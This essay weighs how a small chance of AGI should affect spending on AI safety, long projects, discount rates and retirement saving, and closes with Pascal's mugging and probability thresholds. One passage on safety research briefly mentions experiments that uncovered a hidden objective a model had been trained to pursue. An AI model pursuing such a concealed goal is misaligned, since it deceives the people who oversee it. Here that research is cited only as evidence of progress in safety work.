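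Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, heard this argument at an effective altruism conference in the summer of 2015 and criticised it in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He wrote that when he raised doubts about AI, people usually told him that even a very small chance of reducing the risk would outweigh work on global poverty, given 10^52 possible future people (quoted in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, 2021). He objected that people could use this logic to defend just about anything.

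Bostrom's calculation, which Matthews quoted, gives the estimate of 10^52 lives only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. It then reduces existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", which is 10^−9 × 10^−9 × 10^−2, or 10^−20. Multiplying the two gives

10^50 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives.

But Bostrom says the result is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is only 10^20 lives. Readers in a forum thread, *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, also calculated 10^30 and concluded that he had understated his answer by a factor of ten billion.

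The slip doesn't change Bostrom's conclusion, because 10^20 lives would already outweigh any other use of the money. The exact inputs matter little once the population is this large, whereas an error by a factor of ten billion would change the recommendation in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Matthews's main objection was that the probabilities were made up. A $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of AI, might reduce the chance of extinction by 10^−17. With 10^52 future lives at stake, that would save an expected 10^35 lives. But the true reduction might be nearer 10^−66, which would save far less than a trillionth of a life. Matthews thought the argument depended on knowing which figure was right, and he didn't believe anyone understood the risks well enough to know.

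Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* that people can tell, because 10^−66 is too small to describe anything anyone really believes. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air, which Alexander gave a 10^−12 chance of happening in any given second. A meteorite then hits the researcher (10^−16), and terrorists blow up the building he lands on (10^−15). A newspaper settles on his body, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders were the presidential candidates (10^−4), that they tied (10^−2), and that the researcher has won the Powerball lottery for the second week running (10^−16 for both wins). The product of these probabilities is 10^−65. Anyone who says that a donation has a 10^−66 chance of preventing extinction is saying that this story is ten times more likely than the donation succeeding.

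Alexander thought that rough, invented numbers can still be useful if people check that they are believable. 80,000 Hours had estimated that a doctor saves about four years of healthy life annually through medical work, but could save about 300 by giving away a tenth of a $150,000 salary. Even if the estimate of four were fifty times too low, donating would still save more. Alexander also pointed out that astronomers can calculate the yearly chance of a giant asteroid impact, that it is far above 10^−66, and that Bostrom's argument applies to asteroids too. So someone who avoids the argument about AI by assigning it a smaller probability still has to answer the one about asteroids.

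Alexander was right about 10^−66. With 10^50 expected lives at stake and $14.2 million per life, a $1,000 donation breaks even at a probability of about 10^−54, so any believable probability would justify it. But he gave no evidence for 10^−17 or any other figure, and his reply relies on the size of Bostrom's population. With only the 8 billion people now alive, the same donation breaks even at about 10^−14. An effect of 10^−17 would be worth $1.14, and an effect of 10^−13 would be worth about $11,000. Nobody can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities, so Matthews's objection is much stronger against a calculation about living people than against the calculation he attacked.

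The $1 billion programme lies in this range. Each $1,000 of its budget reduces the chance of extinction by 4 × 10^−13 if the chance of AGI is 0.4%, which passes the test, but by only 10^−16 if the chance of AGI is one in a million, which fails it.

Some people reject Bostrom's calculation for other reasons. It assumes that creating a new person with 50 happy years is at least as valuable as giving 50 more happy years to somebody already alive. Many people disagree, as Lewis (2018) noted in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates are inflated. He begins with a more cautious version, in which Bostrom leaves out space travel and computer minds and still counts 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, then saves 100 million lives. Whether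 probabilities this small should count in a decision at all is a separate question. Alexander agreed with Matthews that arguments relying on them are philosophically shaky. He gave less than a third of his donations to charities working on existential risk, and admitted that he couldn't justify the limit.

### What Matthews later conceded

Eleven years after the conference, Matthews (2026) wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had been wrong about AI. By then he worked for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. They turned out to be worse at predicting its progress than he had expected, or less interested in trying. He now gives much more weight to the people who took AI seriously early, though he still doubts some of their forecasts, such as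 economic growth of 30% a year.

Matthews's concession is mostly about the first factor in the formula. He had thought powerful AI too speculative to plan for, and he changed his mind after seeing it develop. He did not say that anyone can now tell a 10^−17 effect from a smaller one.

Readers of his post disagreed about whether safety work had reduced the danger. One agreed that the early predictions of AI progress had been right, but couldn't name a breakthrough by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 25 years or by Redwood Research, another safety group, in five. He also thought companies would have studied how their models work anyway, because customers want reliable products. Others pointed to experiments in which researchers studied a model's inner workings and found a hidden objective it had been trained to pursue. They also pointed to the government institutes and independent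 testing groups that people in the movement had helped to build. There is evidence of a benefit, but most of it is indirect, since a testing group helps only if its findings change what companies do.

Safety work may also have made things worse. A third reader suggested that early warnings about AI had drawn future company leaders to the subject and brought forward the race to build it. If there is a 60% chance that the $1 billion programme removes 1% of the danger and a 40% chance that it adds 1%, the average reduction is only 0.2%. The break-even probability of AGI then rises fivefold, to about one in 2,300. Alexander's test of believable numbers doesn't help here, because it limits how small an effect can be but doesn't show whether the effect is good or bad.

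### Government spending without future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley thought Bostrom's kind of argument was unsuitable for a democracy because voters would reject its implications. If the loss of all future people outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for measures such as underground colonies, whose residents would be permanently cut off and trained to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley therefore asked what the US government should spend if it used its ordinary methods and valued only American lives.

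Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimated that a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They counted only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

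The government discounts future benefits, so Shulman and Thornley used the highest official rate, 7% a year, and assumed that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits after ten years. This lowers the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they thought more realistic, and less cautious values for lives and discounting, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

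The values for lives and discounting are cautious, but the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgement. They asked the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that all fit the current evidence, and found it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They calculated a 1.85% chance of catastrophe in a decade from published estimates, mostly by Toby Ord, so a 0.1-point reduction would remove about a twentieth of the risk. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect.

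A very low probability of AGI hardly affects the case for the package as a whole, because AI measures account for only about $10 billion of the cost, but it greatly affects the case for those measures. On the cautious assumptions, they have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000 to be worth the money. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at 20% if AGI arrives. On that estimate, measures that remove 1% of the danger are worth their cost if AGI has at least about a 0.8% chance of arriving within the decade. If they remove 10%, the threshold is about 0.08%. If the chance of AGI is one in a million, even measures that removed the whole danger would be worth only about $130 million to the United States.

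### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones reached a much larger figure for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per head ($85,000).

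In Jones's model, AI causes extinction after ten years with a probability of 1% if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk, and each additional dollar removes less than the one before. The model gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the results change when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

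| Change to the model | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after five years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

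Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an extinction risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. It was zero mostly in runs where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

He gives an approximate rule for when any spending is worthwhile:

ξ × T × WTP > 1

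Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger comes, and WTP is what people would pay to avoid the removable risk, as a multiple of one year's GDP. In the standard case, the product of the three is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the extinction risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is 0.3 and the best policy is to spend nothing.

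Spending 15.8% of GDP is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Over ten years, it would cost each American about $134,000 and reduce their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The problem seems to be how the rule handles T. Spending a given share of GDP for ten years instead of one removes roughly ten times as much risk but also costs ten times as much, and the rule appears to include only the first effect. If it included both, the factors of ten would cancel and the total for the standard case would be 0.3, so the model would recommend spending nothing.

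Either way, the model does not support spending by someone who accepts a very small probability of AGI. Jones's rule justifies spending only if the extinction risk is above roughly 0.33%. Even with Ord's 20% as the chance of extinction given AGI, reaching that threshold requires about a 1.7% chance that AGI arrives within the decade, or about 17% if all ten years of cost count. If the chance of arrival is 0.4%, the recommended spending is zero in both cases.

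The $1 billion programme did very well at 0.4% because the example assumed it would remove 1% of the danger. In Jones's standard case, the first $1 billion, about one part in 28,000 of US GDP, removes only about 0.001%. The true figure could be anywhere between the two. A small programme can choose the most promising projects, while a country that spent a seventh of its income on AI safety would soon run out of them. According to a column in DT Next, actual spending is about 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified, so for now the effectiveness of the first few projects matters much more than the average over trillions of dollars.

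### How the XPT's forecasters would divide the money

The superforecasters' answers about funding show the same difference between a little extra money and a total budget. The XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among several existential risks. They also asked how participants would divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Participants answered before and after the tournament.

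Despite their low estimates of the danger, superforecasters gave AI a larger share than any other risk on both questions about extra resources, as did the experts. The only exception in the whole set was the superforecasters' post-tournament answers to the $50 billion question, where nuclear risk came first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the time but should receive less than nuclear risk in total.

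Their forecasts fit this explanation. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and gave AI a 2.13% chance. But they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. Someone who cares mainly about extinction would therefore put AI first, but not necessarily someone who cares about all large catastrophes.

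These answers show that people can think a risk is low and still want more work on it, if others are doing very little. They don't show whether superforecasters thought spending on AI risk was worthwhile in itself, because the superforecasters had to divide the money among existential risks and couldn't keep it or spend it on something else.

### Waiting and lead times

A low probability of AGI in the next few years can be a reason to postpone a precaution but not to abandon it. Suppose a funder in 2022 accepted the superforecasters' median probabilities for AGI of 1.0% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The funder can pay for the $1 billion programme once, either immediately or in 2030, and the programme starts protecting people as soon as it is paid for.

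Waiting until 2030 leaves people unprotected if AGI arrives sooner. At a probability of 1.0%, this loses 8,000 expected lives. But by 2030 researchers should know more about what kind of AI they are dealing with, and any improvement in the programme would help if AGI arrives between 2030 and 2100, which has a probability of 73.8%. The programme would have to become only about 1.4% more effective to make up for the delay. Never paying for it would lose 590,000 expected lives, so the 1% probability for the first eight years doesn't justify going without the programme for the rest of the century.

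The 2015 commenter couldn't use this argument for waiting. He put the probability of AGI arriving at one in a million for the whole century, so he didn't expect it to become likely later, and for him postponing the programme would be almost the same as cancelling it.

Lead times weaken the case for waiting. If the programme takes 20 years to produce anything useful, starting in 2022 protects people from 2042, and starting in 2030 protects them from 2050. The delay then matters if AGI arrives between 2042 and 2050. Assuming a constant yearly hazard between 2030 and 2050, the superforecasters' medians imply about a 7.3% chance of this. The eight-year delay therefore reduces the expected number of lives saved by about 58,000, and the programme would have to become about 13% more effective to compensate. The 1.0% chance of AGI by 2030 doesn't affect this comparison, because the programme would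 not have been ready by then with either start date.

Shulman and Thornley noted a similar complication in their own estimate. The danger from AI may be lower this decade than later, because the critical period could be more than ten years away. But people may be better prepared by then, partly because of work funded now.

Waiting until AGI looks likely is also safe only if the forecasts rise early enough for a funder to prepare the precaution before AGI arrives. Equipment and rules for a particular AI system may take only a few years. Experienced researchers take longer to train, and several of the people Matthews met in 2015 were still students or working on other things.

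Some early spending can be worthwhile just because it makes later spending work faster. If training researchers in the 2020s cut the programme's lead time from 20 years to five, a funder who waited until 2030 to start the programme could have protection in place by 2035 instead of 2050. The chance of AGI arriving between those dates is about 14% on the superforecasters' medians, so the shorter lead time would save about 114,000 lives in expectation.

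## Long projects that AGI could make worthless

Many long projects, such as building a railway, earning a medical degree or saving for a pension, may be worthwhile only if the world in a few decades still resembles this one. A precaution against AGI, by contrast, is useful only if AGI arrives. People planning long projects also need a probability of AGI, but if it is very small, they don't need a precise estimate.

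AGI could destroy the payoff of a long project, leave it unchanged or raise it. If someone trains for ten years for a job that AGI then does for a few dollars an hour, they lose most of the benefit of the training. A flood wall protects a town about equally well with or without AGI. A power station might earn more, because AGI could need a lot of electricity.

Some projects are hard to classify because AGI could make them either less valuable or more valuable. A long medical study loses its purpose if AGI finds the cure first, but its patient records could become more valuable if AGI can learn more from them than people can. A charity's endowment might grow because AGI raises the value of its shares, or the problem the charity was saving up to solve might be gone.

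One formula covers all these cases. If V is the project's value without AGI, p is the probability that AGI arrives before the payoff, and k is the share of the payoff that would survive, then

expected value = V × [(1 − p) + p × k].

The value of k is 0 if AGI would destroy the payoff, 1 if AGI would leave it unchanged, and 2 if AGI would double it.

### A project that AGI would ruin

Suppose a project costs 100 today and pays 250 in 20 years. Planners usually reduce the value of a future benefit by a fixed percentage, the discount rate, for each year of waiting. At a rate of 3%, the payoff has a present value of 250/1.03^20, or 138. If AGI would make the project worthless, k is 0 and the expected value is 138 × (1 − p).

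| Chance of AGI within 20 years | Expected present value | Gain or loss after the cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 138.4 | +38.4 |
| One in a million | 138.4 | +38.4 |
| 0.4% | 137.9 | +37.9 |
| 10% | 124.6 | +24.6 |
| 28% | About 100 | About 0 |
| 45% | 76.1 | −23.9 |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 0.4% for 2043, and the contest judges' range was 10% to 45%. Replacing 0.4% with one in a million raises the project's value by about half a unit, which would rarely change a decision, but replacing it with 45% turns a good project into a bad one.

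The break-even probability is 1 − 100/138.4, or about 28%. It depends only on the ratio of the project's value to its cost, so a project that costs 100 and is worth 100.3 would not be worth funding at a probability of 0.4%. But raising the discount rate from 3% to 3.02% would also make that project not worth funding, and nobody knows the right rate that precisely.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a demanding definition of AGI, so their 0.4% estimate is a poor guide to precautions but a better one for some long projects. Until AGI is cheap and in use everywhere, it is unlikely to make a railway worthless. The estimate is less suited to decisions about training for office work, because AI could take over that work without robots.

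Mainstream opinion now puts the probability of AGI close to the break-even point. The expert panel's forecasts of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 imply roughly 33% by 2046, 20 years from now. At 33%, the project is worth 92 and narrowly fails to break even. A planner therefore has much more to gain from learning whether the right figure is 20% or 35% than from learning whether a very small estimate has two zeros or five after the decimal point.

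### Why the number of zeros matters for precautions

The expected benefit of the $1 billion safety programme in the earlier example is proportional to the probability of AGI, so it is 4,000 times larger at 0.4% than at one in a million. The same change lowers the long project's expected value by only about 0.4%, because the probability that AGI doesn't arrive falls from 99.9999% to 99.6%.

Someone who rounds 0.4% down to zero therefore overvalues the project by only 0.4%. The same rounding makes the safety programme appear to have no benefit, so no price would be low enough to justify it. A company can start a twenty-year investment without deciding whether tiny probabilities deserve any weight, but a government considering whether to pay for precautions has to decide.

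When AGI is almost certain to arrive within the period, small changes in its probability matter more for long projects than for precautions. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% hardly affects the case for precautions, but it cuts the chance that the project pays off from 1% to 0.1%. Doubts about the forecast therefore matter a great deal for long projects. In the earlier example of model error, the forecaster's estimate fell from 99.9% to about 97%, which makes the project about 26 times as likely to pay off.

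The case for a project that AGI would make more valuable also depends on the probability of AGI, but when that probability is very small, its exact size usually doesn't matter. Suppose a power station costs 100 and is worth 80 without AGI and 240 with it. It breaks even at a 12.5% chance of AGI. Its expected value is 80.6 at a 0.4% chance and about 80 at one in a million, so it isn't worth building in either case. The exact size of a very small probability matters only when nearly all of the benefit depends on AGI, as it does for the safety programme.

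### AGI as an addition to the discount rate

Planners can also allow for AGI by raising the discount rate. With a constant hazard h, the chance of no AGI within t years is (1 − h)^t. Discounting at a rate r and multiplying by this chance gives

A constant annual risk that AGI makes a project worthless has the same effect on the project's expected value as a higher discount rate. If a project delivers its benefit after t years, r is the annual discount rate, and h is the probability that AGI arrives in any given year if it hasn't already, then the benefit is multiplied by (1 − h)^t / (1 + r)^t. This equals 1 / (1 + r′)^t, where r′ = (r + h)/(1 − h), or roughly r + h when both are small.

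A 0.4% chance of AGI within 20 years adds 0.02 percentage points to the discount rate, a 10% chance adds 0.5 points, and a 45% chance adds 3.1. The project's payoff is equivalent to a return of 4.7% a year, so the project is worthwhile only if the addition to the 3% rate is less than about 1.7 points.

This shortcut assumes that AGI destroys the whole payoff. If AGI would destroy only half of it, the project is still worth 107 at a 45% chance of AGI, so it goes ahead. If AGI would destroy less than about 28% of the payoff, the project is worth its cost even if AGI is certain. If AGI would raise the payoff, the planner would have to subtract from the discount rate.

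The shortcut also assumes that the loss happens as soon as AGI arrives. If companies and governments took ten years to put AGI to use, only an arrival in the first ten years would make a payoff in year 20 worthless. If the chance of arrival over 20 years is 45% and the hazard is constant, the chance in the first ten years is 26%. The project is then worth 103, so a ten-year delay in adoption is enough to make it worth doing.

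Adding a constant hazard to the discount rate fails for very long projects because nobody knows the hazard. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that the hazard is 5% a year and a 50% chance that AGI is impossible. The chance of no AGI is then 68% after 20 years, the same as with a constant hazard of 1.9% a year. Over 100 years, that constant hazard would leave only about a 14% chance of no AGI, but the planner's own estimate is just over 50%, because AGI may be impossible. The right addition to the discount rate therefore falls as the project gets longer, from 1.9 percentage points over 20 years to about 0.7 over 100.

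### What official appraisals include

The UK government has used a discount rate in a similar way. Its departments assess spending plans with the Green Book, the finance ministry's manual. The supplement on discount rates, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), sets the rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years. Of this, 0.5 percentage points are for impatience and 2 points are for the expectation that people will be richer and so gain less from each extra pound. The remaining point is for "catastrophic risk", meaning unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out.

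An allowance of one percentage point equals about an 18% chance of losing all of a project's benefits over 20 years. That is far more than anyone who accepts 0.4% would need for AGI, but the expert panel's forecasts imply a hazard of 1.7% a year for AGI alone. The guidance doesn't mention AI or projects becoming obsolete. Its example of a catastrophic risk is a natural disaster unconnected with the project.

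Earlier editions of the Green Book mentioned obsolescence. Freeman and Groom (2026) traced how the definition changed in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the Treasury commissioned as an independent review. The 2003 edition listed technological advances that make projects obsolete too early, along with natural disasters and major wars. The 2018 edition still referred to "unforeseeable and rapid technological advances", but the 2026 edition does not.

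The allowance was 1% in all three editions, so removing the words didn't change any appraisal. Freeman and Groom found that the number came from four papers. Three used the chance that an individual dies in a given year, and the fourth used the perceived risk that humanity would end within 100 years, so the number had never been an estimate of obsolescence.

Mark Freeman and Ben Groom recommended a standard rate of 3% and said that the risk of obsolescence doesn't belong in the discount rate. Planners should instead give the new technology a probability and include it when they estimate the project's benefits. In the example, that means keeping the rate at 3% and multiplying the payoff of 250 by the chance that AGI hasn't ruined it. This method can also handle partial losses and slow adoption, which a higher discount rate can't.

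However, Freeman and Groom's summary of their findings doesn't mention AI or suggest a probability for any technology. A department that followed their advice would know where to put the chance of AGI in its calculation, but would have to find an estimate elsewhere.

For the largest projects, they recommended a detailed study of the effects on people's welfare instead of a standard discount rate, because projects that could transform a region or the economy may change the growth rate itself. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a response from the UK's professional body for actuaries, includes technological innovation among the transformational changes that governments now face. AGI could change the growth rate regardless of the project.

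Faster growth can make even an undamaged payoff less valuable, because the people who receive it will be richer and gain less from it. In Freeman and Groom's formula, each extra percentage point of growth in consumption per person adds 1.25 points to the discount rate. If AGI raised growth from the 1.5% a year they assume to 5% for the whole 20 years, the discount rate would rise from 3% to about 7.4%, and the payoff of 250 would be worth 60 today.

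### Pensions and training

People have discussed AGI's effect on retirement saving more openly than its effect on any other long investment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted in 2023 that some people who thought AGI was imminent were neglecting to save or have children. In January 2026, Elon Musk told people on a podcast not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "It won't matter", according to Fortune (2026). He expected AI and robots to end scarcity, but admitted that he was more optimistic than most.

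According to HousingWire, Musk said that saving for retirement would be irrelevant "If any of the things that we said are true", but he gave no probability that they were. For his conclusion to hold, AGI must arrive and the new wealth must reach retired people, perhaps through the "universal high income" he has suggested. Someone who thinks AGI has a 45% chance of arriving before they retire, and a 50% chance of providing for them if it does, has a 22.5% chance of not needing their savings.

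Denkenberger (2025) proposes a more moderate rule in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a draft he posted on a forum. The saver estimates the probability that transformative AI will not occur before retirement, and saves that percentage of the normal amount. A person who would normally save 15% of their income and gives transformative AI a 45% chance of occurring by then would save 55% as much, or 8.3% of their income. At a 0.4% chance, they would save 14.9%.

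Denkenberger's rule treats savings like the project in the example, whose value falls in proportion to the chance of AGI. But people save partly to avoid being poor, and someone who halves their savings could lose much more than half of the benefit. The right amount to save depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to a person as they get richer.

Suppose a saver will have no other income in retirement, and AGI would make their savings unnecessary. If each doubling of their spending halves the value of an extra dollar to them, and they would normally save 15%, they should save 8.8% when the chance of AGI is 45%, which is close to what Denkenberger's rule gives. If each doubling cuts that value to an eighth, they should save 12.6%. In both cases, they should save something unless they are certain that AGI will provide for them.

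Critics of Musk's advice made the same point without the arithmetic. An opinion piece on Fox News called the advice reckless for ordinary Americans, because Musk has hundreds of billions of dollars and can afford to be wrong. Schrager calls herself an AI optimist and has money in a fund that would gain if AI made the economy richer, but she also rejected the advice. She argued in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics.

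Denkenberger mentions that some people suggest saving more than usual, the opposite of Musk's conclusion. If AGI lowered wages but raised the profits of companies that use it, shareholders would gain while people who live on their pay would lose. AGI would then make savings worth more, at least for people who had invested in companies whose profits rose.

Training has a different weakness, since people can't sell their skills to invest in something else. A student also needs a forecast for a particular occupation, which may differ greatly from a forecast for AGI. According to 80,000 Hours, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median chance of 10% that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. But they gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047.

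A course with the same costs and payoffs as the example would be worth 125 if the chance of AGI were 10% and 69 if it were 50%. A student planning a career in AI research could justify either enrolling or not enrolling by citing different answers from the same survey. The four extra years can't explain such a wide gap.

80,000 Hours also compares AGI to an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode, a warning a passenger shouldn't ignore just because the experts disagree. A planner should take a 30% probability of AGI seriously too, because it would reduce the example project's value to 97, just below its cost. But a passenger can usually take another flight, while a person who gives up a career or a pension because of a forecast may not be able to recover it if the forecast is wrong.

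### Building in stages

A planner who is unsure about AGI may be able to start a project without committing to pay for all of it. For decisions that are hard to reverse, Freeman and Groom recommend a "real options" approach, which includes the value of being able to expand, shrink or leave a project later. An ordinary present-value calculation leaves that value out.

Suppose the planner can spend 20 now on design and land, then decide in year 5 whether to spend another 100 on construction. The payoff is still 250 in year 20. The later 100 has a present value of 86, so the staged version costs 106 in total, 6 more than building at once, but it lets the planner cancel construction. Assume for now that by year 5 it will be clear whether AGI will ruin the payoff.

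| Chance that AGI ruins the payoff | Gain or loss from building at once | Gain or loss from building in stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | +37.9 | +31.9 |
| 10% | +24.6 | +26.9 |
| 45% | −23.9 | +8.7 |
| 70% | −58.5 | −4.4 |

Below a probability of about 7%, the planner should build at once, because the chance to cancel isn't worth the extra cost of building in stages. Between 7% and 62%, building in stages is better, and above 62% the planner shouldn't start. Someone who accepts a very small probability of AGI therefore has little reason to pay for flexibility because of AGI, though they may want it for other reasons.

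These results depend on how much the planner learns by year 5, because waiting is valuable only if the planner learns about the risk in the remaining years. Suppose the hazard is constant, the chance of AGI over 20 years is 45%, and the planner learns only whether AGI has already arrived. If it hasn't, it still has a 36% chance of arriving before the payoff, and construction is barely worth its cost. The staged project then loses about 18 in expectation, almost as much as building at once.

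Forecasts can change a lot in five years. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus estimate for AGI fell from 50 years away to five over four years, and it has since moved later by two years. A planner who had split a project into stages in 2020 would have had good reason to reconsider it before construction. But a changed forecast still leaves the outcome uncertain, so the value of building in stages lies between the two calculations.

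Some long investments can be cashed out early, as American retirement accounts usually can for a 10% penalty and any tax due. A saver who later becomes convinced that AGI will provide for them can withdraw the money and lose only part of it. If they instead stop saving at 40 because AGI seems near, and it hasn't arrived by 60, they will have lost twenty years of contributions and the returns on them.

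## Whether very small probabilities should be ignored

If a planner rounds a 0.4% chance of AGI down to zero, their estimate of a railway's value will barely change, but they will see no reason to pay for any precaution against AGI. Some philosophers still think people should round all sufficiently small probabilities down to zero. They argue that anyone who doesn't will make absurd choices whenever somebody promises a large enough reward.

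The best-known example is Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16) chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. The expected gain is

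10^18 × 10^−16 − 1 = 99 happy days,

so Pascal hands over his wallet.

Pascal might have replied that bigger promises are less believable. If his probability fell faster than the reward grew, no promise would be big enough to persuade him. Yudkowsky explains in his post why this is hard to guarantee. In common formal versions of Occam's razor, a claim becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer, but a short description can name an enormous number. In one mathematical notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more arrow makes the claim only slightly longer, but 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes.

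The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason for doubt. In a world with that many people, very few could control what happens to all the others, so the chance of being one of those few should shrink as the number of people grows. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that this argument is weaker if the mugger offers to extend Pascal's own life, because having great control over your own future isn't so surprising.

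Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view behind Pascal's choice. A fanatic thinks that, for any certain gain and any probability above zero, some finite gain is so large that having that probability of getting it is better than having the certain gain. Anyone who maximises expected value has to agree if value has no upper limit. A probability p of a gain U has a higher expected value than a certain gain u whenever U is greater than u/p. If p is one in a trillion, U must be more than a trillion times u, and without an upper limit some possible gain is always that large.

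In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger cites research on human extinction instead of claiming magical powers. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for the billion years it should remain habitable, there will be about 10 quadrillion future lives. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving them all is worth ten lives in expectation. Bostrom's calculation about future generations, which Matthews criticised, has the same form.

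### The case for a threshold

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities in the early 18th century, to solve a puzzle now called the St. Petersburg paradox. Somebody flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8), so the total is infinite. Yet paying even a million dollars for one game seems absurd, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out.

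The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men aged 47 and 37. Bradley Monton sets it far lower, at one in 2 quadrillion, and thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds. Someone who ignores every outcome below the threshold would value the coin game at about $13 using Buffon's threshold and about $50 using Monton's.

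In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton mainly argues that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up needlessly "poor and on death's door". The usual defence of expected value, that gains and losses average out over many choices, offers little reassurance when the chance of winning is very small. A person who makes a thousand bets in a lifetime, each with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, has a 99.9% chance of losing them all.

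### How dividing the future changes the answer

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of a 0.4% chance of AGI within 20 years averages about one in 20,000 per quarter. A government that ignored probabilities below Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 and considered AGI one quarter at a time would ignore it for the whole 20 years. If it considered the 20 years together, it would have to take AGI seriously, because 0.4% is 40 times the threshold.

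With a lower threshold, the windows just have to be shorter. The table shows the longest window in which the chance of AGI is no higher than each threshold, assuming a constant hazard.

| Threshold | If the chance of AGI is 0.4% over 20 years | If it is one in a million over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 months | The whole century |
| 1 in 144,768 | 13 days | The whole century |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | 0.00008 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

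Even the expert panel's 1.7% a year falls below Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 if it is split into one-day windows. Buffon's own example, a one in 10,000 chance of dying each day, has the same weakness. That risk adds up to about 3.6% over a year, but a man who ignored it every day would never see a reason to write a will.

Outcomes can also be divided by their details. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, point out that a guaranteed year of happy life can count as one certain outcome or as a trillion slightly different ones, each too improbable to matter. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that anyone who ignores improbable outcomes cannot avoid this dependence on how the possibilities are divided.

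### Repairing the threshold

Kosonen discusses a repair that treats outcomes as the same if they are equally good or bad. If AGI would do the same amount of harm in any quarter, the 80 quarters become one outcome with a probability of 0.4%. But people would lose more years of life from an extinction in 2027 than from one in 2043, so the outcomes are not quite equally bad and have to be separated again.

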